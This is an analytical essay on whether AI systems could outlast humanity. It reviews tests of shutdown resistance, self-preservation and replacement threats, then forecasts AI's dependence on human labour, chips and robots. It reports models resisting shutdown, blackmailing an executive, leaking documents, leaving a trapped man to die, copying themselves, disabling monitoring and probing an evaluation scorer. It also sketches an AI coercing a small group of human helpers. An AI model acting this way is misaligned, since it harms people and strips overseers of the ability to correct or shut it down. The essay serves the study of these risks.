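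The AI could protect itself by running different software at different sites, so that a flaw in one was unlikely to affect the others. But it would then have to make sure all the systems had the same goals, which is the successor problem again, and if it failed, the systems might fight each other. Even identical copies might fight if each cared only about what it achieved itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar trade-off between a centralised AI, which is more vulnerable to bugs, and a decentralised one, which is more prone to war.

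How serious this choice is depends on whether the AI has rivals. An AI that controls everything can stop improving once it is capable enough, spend ten thousand years looking for flaws in its software, and test each change at one site before making it at the others. The lock-in argument is most convincing for this type of AI, because its risk could plausibly fall fast enough. An AI with rivals may not be able to stop improving, since others could overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect such an AI to choose riskier ways of improving itself, and it would have to rely on each new version before it had finished looking for flaws in the last one.

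## What tests of present AI systems show about self-preservation

Since 2025, researchers have tested what existing models do when someone is about to switch them off. Whether AI would outlast humanity depends partly on whether AI systems act to preserve themselves, and on whether they do so because of a stable aim. A model can resist shutdown without having a stable aim, which would show up in many situations and persist even if someone reworded an instruction.

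A model that resists shutdown may be trying to finish its task, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. It may have received conflicting instructions without a clear priority between them. It may be imitating the AI characters in the text it was trained on. Or it may have a drive to survive that doesn't depend on any task. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single test, so the most useful evidence comes from tests they repeated with one thing changed.

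### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad, the models learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

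Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Changing the instructions greatly changed how often the models resisted. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task reduced its rate only to 67%, while telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

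Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than when it was in the user's message, according to the study's abstract, which a reader quoted under Boudry's essay for Human Progress. This effect may explain why the abstract reports resistance rates of up to 97% despite an explicit instruction, and why Chin reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 even under the strongest wording.

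Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports further controls in a similar set-up. The team ran its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1,000 times in each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
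| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7% overstates resistance, because the team counted any delay as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in answers early. The last two rows are the most informative, because a drive to survive should lead a model to resist both when it faces replacement and when it has finished its work and only its own existence is at stake. Gemini didn't resist in either case, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in about 500 runs each.

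These controls count against a strong drive to survive, but they don't rule out a weak one. A run of 1,000 trials without a refusal is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 0.3%. According to Chin, the models Palisade tested also resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which suggests a drive to survive.

Confusion and a wish to finish the task are harder to separate, because an instruction that puts shutdown first both removes the confusion and outranks the task. A reader of DeepMind's report doubted that the models were confused, and asked whether a person told to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz would try to hide it. One of the investigators replied that an escape room was a better comparison, since a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this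 reply some support. In the version with advance instructions, 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

### Newer models and verified requests

A model might also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let models check by verifying the sender's signature before responding. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents and developers working on software. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 recordings from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

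Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three collections.

When the researchers removed the signature check, every model became less compliant on at least one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, where Qwen had done worst, its noncompliance rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt that the request is genuine. Readiness to stop isn't always a good sign, because a model may also obey fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 that the researchers had planted in files, while Qwen obeyed none.

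Some models verified a request and carried on anyway. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures, or slightly under 1% of all tests there, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Doubt about the sender can't easily explain these cases, but often the model was putting its task first. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, verified a shutdown request and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Models said that the task came first in 12% to 26% of their failures to comply, depending on the collection. Any answers that cited the model's own survival fell into a residual group of 8% to 17%.

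In all three collections, models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task. This would be expected if they were resisting in order to finish, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. However, the cancellation message was also the only one that didn't tell the model to stop, so it may have seemed less threatening. In the developers' sessions, non-compliance was 0.4% when a human overseer ordered the model to terminate and 0.3% when the team had cancelled the task, which suggests that mentioning termination didn't provoke the resistance.

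### A threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a harsher test. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The emails implied that honest objections would fail, so blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement.

In one version, the model had orders to promote American interests, and its replacement would not share that goal. In another, it had no assigned goal, and the emails promised that the replacement would have the same priorities and simply perform better. Anthropic also ran a test with no threat at all, in which the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in service but its goal conflicted with the firm's new plans. There it could serve its goal by leaking documents to a rival. The table gives results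 for seven of the models, from 100 runs of each test:

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
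| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once.

Blackmail and leaking are different acts, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others. But GPT-4.1 behaved like a system protecting its goal. It almost always leaked when only its goal was at stake, and it stopped blackmailing when only its position was at stake. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way. Its situation was much like that of the older pi machine, which should give way to a faster successor with the same goal, yet it blackmailed 86% of the time.

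This is the best evidence in these studies for a motive beyond the task, but it is ambiguous. The pi machine would also resist replacement if it distrusted its successor, and some models objected that nobody could verify the promise about the replacement's priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. A few wrote things like "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

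A test by Migliarini and colleagues (2026), which Mao describes, could help to distinguish a model that favours itself from one that distrusts upgrades in general. It asks a model to decide whether a company should replace its current software with a new candidate. Sometimes the model plays the current software and sometimes the candidate. A model that distrusts upgrades in general should object in both roles. If it invents switching costs when it plays the current software but dismisses the same costs when it plays the candidate, it is favouring itself.

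Telling models not to misbehave reduced the misbehavior but did not eliminate it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. In a version with both a threat and a goal conflict, an order not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a life-threatening emergency and the model could prevent his rescue. Seven of the ten models in the published results left him to die more than half the time.

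These rates don't measure how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Anthropic had rewritten its prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and it knew of no similar case outside a test. It also warned that presenting the affair and the shutdown together might have encouraged the models to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. On the other hand, the models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided it wasn't. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, so this comparison is only suggestive.

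Researchers have found smaller effects in other tests. Chin reports that when Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement about 2% of the time. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests with the strong goal and less than 1% without it. This fits the view that models protect themselves to achieve a goal, though o1 still occasionally tried to disable monitoring without the strong goal.

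### Learning self-preservation from text

Anthropic has since come to favour imitation as an explanation for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, which taught them little about how to behave when they could use tools. They think the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it then relied less on the character it had learned to play.

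If stories caused the blackmail, training on better stories should reduce it. The researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fiction about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on thousands of near-copies of the tests, in which the assistant behaved correctly, had a much smaller effect, reducing misbehaviour from 22% to 15% on average across three tests. The rate fell to about 3% only when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values.

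According to Chin, recent Claude models have blackmail rates at or near 0% in the original test. This is less reassuring for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached that rate by training on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

Researchers can also produce self-preservation by training models on text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers to questions such as "Are you alive?", in which the assistant explains what would be lost if it stopped running. It then tests the models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Models trained on the most fully rewritten answers showed the strongest self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 because the model argued clearly for its continued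 operation, though it neither refused to comply nor deceived anyone.

An older result is some evidence against the idea that models only copy the text they first learned from. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that those with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But that training might also have made them better at playing an AI. The same paper mentions work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on models that act to preserve another model, which a drive for their own survival wouldn't explain.

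I think the training experiments are better evidence of where the tendency can come from than of whether it is a real drive to survive or imitation. Training a model on different fiction might also weaken a real drive that it had picked up from science fiction. Blackmail would harm an executive just as much if the model were only playing a part.

### Whether any of this is a stable aim

Boudry accepts that the results are worrying but denies that they reveal a desire to survive. He told the reader who had cited Palisade's study that the same models resist in one set-up and comply in another, as he would expect from role-play. Likewise, he said, ChatGPT writing someone a love letter wouldn't show that it was in love. The reader answered that if a model can care about answering a question correctly, it can also care about staying on to answer it.

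Under the definition of wanting used here, a model that avoids shutdown because doing so makes it more likely to finish its task does want to stay on, so the reader is right about the individual episode. But as Boudry argues, that want may disappear when the task ends.

Readers of DeepMind's report argued over how much that matters. One critic thought the risk would be much the same without a stable aim of survival, because a capable model could work out in every session that shutdown would stop it from achieving its current goal. One of the investigators disagreed, because if a model's goals come from its instructions, people can also instruct it to put allowing shutdown first. He was far more worried about models with long-term, unbounded goals that nobody had given them.

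An AI system that resists shutdown to finish a task may have no reason to make sure it can outlast humanity. Suppose a million copies of a model each have a two-hour task, and each realises that it must keep running to finish. Every copy has a reason to resist shutdown for two hours, but none has a reason to open a copper mine to supply replacement hardware once humans are gone. A copy with a task lasting decades might have such a reason, and so might a model that had come to value completing tasks in general.

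In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. A commenter on an essay by Benjamin Todd sees the incident as evidence that completing tasks can become a goal in itself, so that models seek out resources to complete more of them. Such a goal would have no obvious end. But the agents could also have tried to understand the scorer for the sake of a goal that ended with the evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how far ahead their goals extended.

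### Staying alive in a simulation

A model can appear self-preserving in a shutdown test by keeping one process running for a few more minutes, which takes much less skill than surviving long term. Simulations in which agents have to feed themselves come closer to testing the skill needed for long-term survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes one based on Sugarscape, a simple simulated society from the 1990s. Its agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are told about their surroundings and the actions they can take, but are not told to survive.

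Each agent has a store of energy and dies when it is used up. Standing still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2, so an agent with 100 units that finds no food lasts 100 steps if it stays put and 50 if it keeps moving to look for food. Reproducing uses 150 units. An agent that reproduces with 160 units has 10 left, enough for five moves, so it risks its own survival to produce offspring.

A simulated world like this can show whether a model tries to keep itself alive without being told to, and whether it plans far enough ahead to avoid starving. But even an agent that never died in the simulation would not have shown that AI could run without people, because the simulated food grows back by itself, while an AI that outlived humanity would have to maintain its power stations and replace its chips.

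### Short tests and long aims

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic enough tests of the most dangerous behaviours.

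More realistic tests would still have limitations. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, and a goal acquired by accident in training might lead to more resistance to shutdown.

Compliance is also hard to interpret when an AI might have goals for the distant future. Suppose one model's goals concern only its present task, another's concern the next thousand years, and both receive a clear order to shut down. The first may comply because the order outranks the task. The second may comply because its developer will keep its weights, so ending one running copy does little to set back its goals, or because resisting would lead to retraining and the loss of those goals.

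Researchers could try to measure goal span by offering a model a choice between doing well now and securing something for later. But tests that cover a year would reveal little about how the model values outcomes a millennium away. If one AI values each year 1% less than the one before, and another values each year 0.1% less, an outcome a year from now keeps 99% of its value for the first and 99.9% for the second. That difference would be very hard to detect in a model whose answers change with the wording of a prompt. An outcome a thousand years from now keeps 0.004% of its value for the first AI and 37% for the second.

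## How long AI systems will depend on human labour

To pursue long-term goals without people, an AI would first have to survive the immediate loss of their labour. Its survival would depend on how much people were still doing to keep its computers running. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to operate without human labour within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

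### What a self-sufficient AI population would need

Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026, when commentators were arguing over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as AGI. She wanted a milestone that left less room for argument. She defined it as the point at which AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

The AI systems' first task would be to keep themselves running. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, data centres and chips, and eventually replace them. Making more copies would be easy at first, because the AI systems could write more efficient code or train smaller models that needed less hardware. Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out. The robots would then have to extract high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and make the wafers into chips with lithography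 machines, which use light to print circuit patterns. The new chips would need new buildings and power stations. When a mine was exhausted, the AI systems would have to find another source or a substitute, which Cotra thinks would eventually require new science.

Every step has its own suppliers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra pointed out that chip factories use machines built by other machines, which were themselves built by other machines, and so on down to raw materials. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate for the magazine *Asterisk*, found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy.

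### The first week and the first decade

Electricity would probably fail first. National Geographic and The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* both used a hypothetical zombie attack to estimate how long power stations would run without staff. According to National Geographic, fossil-fuel plants shut down within 24 hours if their fuel stops arriving. Experts told The Straight Dope that most North American gas pipelines would hold their pressure for only one to three days. Most hydroelectric plants would keep running for days or weeks. Data centres often have backup generators, but according to Practical Engineering (2022), their fuel would last little more than a day or two.

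These rough figures come from articles for general readers and assume that nobody is at the controls. An AI that could work the controls remotely would last longer, until the fuel ran out or something broke. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries wouldn't need fuel deliveries but would still need repairs.

Chips also malfunction long before they wear out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two and a half years of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. The machines that held the GPUs were available 99.5% of the time, equivalent to about seven minutes of downtime a day. Engineers kept availability that high by watching for errors, restarting machines and replacing faulty GPUs. One error took a machine out of service for 23 hours. Another, a memory fault during testing,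 continued for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset. An AI could do the monitoring and much of the restarting, but it would need people or robots to replace failed chips.

People disagree about how long AI chips last. Channels TV's *AI's $400bn Problem* (2025) reports that two critics of the industry's accounting give them two or three years, while the chipmaker Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years and cites an unnamed architect at Google. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced a very similar claim to a tweet by an anonymous investor, who quoted an anonymous Google architect. Goedecke suspects a research firm paid the architect to sound confident.

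The shorter estimates also partly reflect how soon companies want new chips. A newer chip does much more work for the same electricity, so replacing an old one that still works can be profitable. An AI without competitors could keep using its old chips.

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 GPUs. By Goedecke's reading of the data, more than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years the figure was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's operators had to carry out three rounds of rework. According to Oak Ridge, one unexpected problem was that silver sulphide corroded a small component on the GPU boards from 2016 onwards.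 AI systems on their own would have had to notice the corrosion, work out the cause and fix thousands of boards.

Channels TV also cites a study by Meta that found an annual failure rate of 9%. If every failure were permanent, the rate stayed the same and nobody made new chips, the stock would shrink like this:

| Years without new chips | Share of chips still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 39% |
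| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.9% |

Failures would probably become more common with age, so the later rows may overstate survival. But on these figures, about 9,000 of a million chips would still work after fifty years. If AI systems had secure power and robots that could do repairs, they would dwindle over decades and could use that time to learn to make chips.

AI systems wouldn't have to make many chips at first. If they had a million chips and 9% failed each year, they would need 90,000 new ones a year to replace their losses. If they could make only 30,000 a year, the stock would fall and level off at about 333,000, where losses would equal output. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can first produce anything in an industry without people. No major industry has ever reached it. Without farmers, for example, tractors and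 combine harvesters would sit idle.

Cotra distinguishes adequacy from "supremacy", the point at which removing people would increase output, as it now does in chess. AI systems could become able to survive without people long before supremacy, while people still did many of the jobs better. That could make it hard to notice when AI systems stop needing people. Cotra thinks nobody will hand an industry over to machines that can only just run it, so nobody will find out exactly when they first could.

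### Bodies and brains

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could direct human workers to build robots for them, and perhaps within a year or two the robots could do all the physical work of making more AI systems. In a January 2026 post, she wrote that AI systems could become self-sufficient within five years. She believes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries.

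Lee puts the chance that AI systems become self-sufficient within twenty years below 10%, and the chance that they never do at 10% or 20%. He gives these odds because he expects them to lack bodies, not because he doubts their intelligence. As Cotra reminded him, he had said he wouldn't be surprised if they had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

Lee's intuition comes from reporting on robots that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots from the company Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee can't think of any major hardware breakthrough they needed. Ten years ago, Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long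 the rest would take. Now that the technology works, the company still needs years to build up its fleet.

Cotra draws a different lesson from driverless cars, which she thinks needed better software more than better hardware. She thinks the same is probably true of humanoid robots, in which case advances in AI could make existing robots much more useful. She also doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay AI's spread through the AI industry by more than a couple of years once it was capable enough. Waymo needs the approval of regulators and the trust of passengers, but a chipmaker could automate its own factories with little outside approval.

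Lee's first complaint about robots' bodies concerns their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose essay came up in the debate, argues further that we lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Collier mentioned the usual reply, that a robot might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as some driverless cars use lasers to supplement cameras. There is some evidence for this reply. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Physical Intelligence has got robots to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

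Lee's second complaint, about durability, seems harder to answer with better software. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. The number of robots at work is roughly annual production multiplied by each robot's working life in years. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, 50 million would be at work. If each lasted only a week, there would be fewer than 200,000.

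Output may reach that scale sooner than Lee thinks. He expects the step from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots to take ten to twenty years. In a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million looks plausible. If output were 5 million in 2031 and doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2035.

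The main constraint on producing humanoid robots is the supply of high-precision reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement at a joint. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, so solving Lee's first problem would make robots harder to mass-produce. Assembly looks easier, since factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. If robots could do that work, about 1% of one year's robots would be enough.

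But the clock in this scenario starts when a useful robot exists, and Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when that will be.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

AI systems would also have to know how to run the factories. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production without the unwritten knowledge of thousands of workers in Taiwan, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

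AI systems would face the same problem with a deadline, since their chips would be failing while they learned. If 9% of the chips failed each year, 6% would be left after a thirty-year restart. That might be enough if they started with millions, but they would be in a much worse position if they also needed chips for the robots doing the experiments.

Cotra thinks companies would already have trained AI systems on this kind of knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. Future systems might also be better at learning unfamiliar jobs, by reading about them and then improving through trial and error.

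Lee questioned the profits from automating chip factories further. He assumes that they have already automated most of their routine work, and he doubts that replacing the remaining staff would make the machines run dramatically faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, and suggested that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise might be holding them back in America. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to get that expertise into AI systems, which supports Cotra's case more than his.

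As Collier said, a chip factory may be worth automating completely, but there is little incentive to replace the last workers making the thousands of components further up the supply chain.

### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the operation. For example, a robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it. This partial automation could continue for a long time because it makes economic sense at every stage, and it would leave people with essential work in almost every workplace.

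Cotra expects AI systems to become able to do the remaining tasks together, rather than one by one. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. Later, models trained on a very broad range of text learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. She thinks general-purpose robots will gain physical skills in a similar way, including the ability to do tasks that nobody trained them for.

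Two people could agree about every individual job and still reach forecasts as far apart as Cotra's and Lee's if they disagree about whether robots' success at one job is independent of their success at the others. Suppose AI production includes 500 difficult jobs, each with a 99% chance of being within a robot's abilities by 2036. If the jobs are independent, the chance that robots can do all 500 is 0.7%. If a single technology would let robots do either all of them or none, the chance is 99%.

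Neither extreme is realistic, because general skills would help with many jobs at once, but a mine and a chip factory also present different problems. Lee's expectation is a safer guide to what companies will do while labour is available than to what AI systems could do in an emergency. A company may employ someone to carry parts because a robot would cost more, but the robot might be able to do the job if the employee died.

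### Machines too small to need hands

AI systems might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks AI hardware might eventually resemble bacteria, which can multiply within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI systems running on such hardware would not need quartz mines or lithography machines.

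*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence could build its own civilisation starting from existing industry. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories, or today's DNA-synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Humans, after all, started with nothing on the savannah and built a technological civilisation.

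The comparison leaves out that those humans could feed themselves and have children without any industry, so they could take a very long time. If an AI that runs on chips kills people before the new machines work, it has to finish those machines before its chips fail. Tiny self-copying machines matter to the forecast because they would let AI systems maintain and reproduce themselves without industry, as living things already do.

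Lee doesn't rule this out, which is partly why he stops short of predicting that self-sufficiency will never happen. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks matching the body might likewise take a completely different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on a quicker route, because she and Lee disagree about how fast systems much cleverer than people would discover new technology, and experience with robots and driverless cars provides little evidence about that.

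### How many people AI would still need

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks this number will become dangerously low well before it reaches zero. If AI needed a million people, it would have to keep a large part of society working. If it needed only a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to keep it running after everyone else had died.

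An AI's ability to recruit the people it needed would also depend on whether they had to be specialists. AI Impacts doubted that an AI could win over all the specialists it needed, but Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. The AI would then supply the expertise, so it could recruit whoever was easiest to persuade or threaten.

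Lee accepted that an AI could run a whole society in this way if people were willing, though he hoped they would refuse. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people filling in the gaps, as in the most automated factories today. Lee still thought a few thousand was too few, because the gaps are all over the world. People have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a mine in Chile produces something essential and its robots can do only 99% of the work, somebody has to be there to do the rest.

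He also argued that if a thousand workers were enough, an AI would hardly need people, because it could use a thousand unreliable humanoid robots and keep repairing them, even if each one broke down every week. This is a good reply to the idea that a thousand workers could do everything. It is weaker against Cotra's version, in which people do only what robots can't, because repairs don't make a clumsy robot more dexterous.

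Lee's point about geography depends on the size of the AI population. Suppose that AI production requires 500 kinds of site, from quartz mines to power stations, and that each site needs 20 people for the jobs robots can't do. A population small enough to be supplied by one site of each kind would need 10,000 people. A population that needed a thousand sites of each kind would need 10 million. An AI population willing to shrink could therefore get by with far fewer people than the present industry employs. But it would be fragile, since a flood at its only quartz mine could cut off its supply of chips.

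### What would count as evidence

Cotra and Lee would watch many of the same indicators, including how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are. Cotra would also like a graph of improvements in robotic hands, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee is particularly interested in cost and ease of repair. He would take the rapid spread of cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if they had poor hands, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

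Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same firm's figures, puts third-quarter shipments at over 16,000, about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole of 2025.

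Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ, so the total is less clear than the trend. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global's figure of about 19,100 worldwide in the first half of the year. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an industry report that counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the same period.

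Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. Output would have to double between seven and eight times to get from there to 10 million a year, enough to keep 50 million robots at work if each lasted five years. When that happens depends heavily on the pace:

| If output doubles every | It reaches 10 million a year in about |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 |
| 12 months | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2041 |

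Denain and Rivière found a doubling time of six months up to 2025, but they warn against relying on it because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 robots this year and half a million a year by 2030, which means doubling roughly every 16 months. If that growth continued, the total would reach 10 million a year in about 2036.

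The robots' uses are less certain than their numbers. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts robots that perform for paying customers as commercial. ITHome's report attributes most of the third quarter's growth to places such as theme parks and shops. Counterpoint's associate director said uses in manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

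Robot hands have improved somewhat, at least by their makers' account. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that a company spun off from AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, has produced over 15,000 dexterous hands. The company's newest hand can sense touch over its whole surface. This is relevant to Brooks's complaint about missing sensors, but robots still have to collect the touch data and learn from it.

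Robots are also beginning to do the kind of maintenance that an AI's power supply would need. At a conference in Beijing in August 2026, a Tien Kung 3.0 humanoid used a handheld testing device to check high-voltage cabinets for faults. Its makers say their robots already inspect electrical equipment in several Chinese provinces. Another company's wall-climbing robots grind and inspect the welds of a large storage tank in four days, which takes workers at least fifteen. However, finding a fault is easier than fixing one, and the climbing robots are specialised machines of the sort Lee expects to work alongside people for a long time.

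He and Cotra would judge that sort of progress differently. She would count any machine that took over a step in AI production, humanoid or not. He thinks specialised machines could advance rapidly while people stayed essential, so he would be more impressed by humanoids that companies could readily use in many different jobs. Shipment figures can't settle this, and they don't show how often the robots break down or who repairs them.

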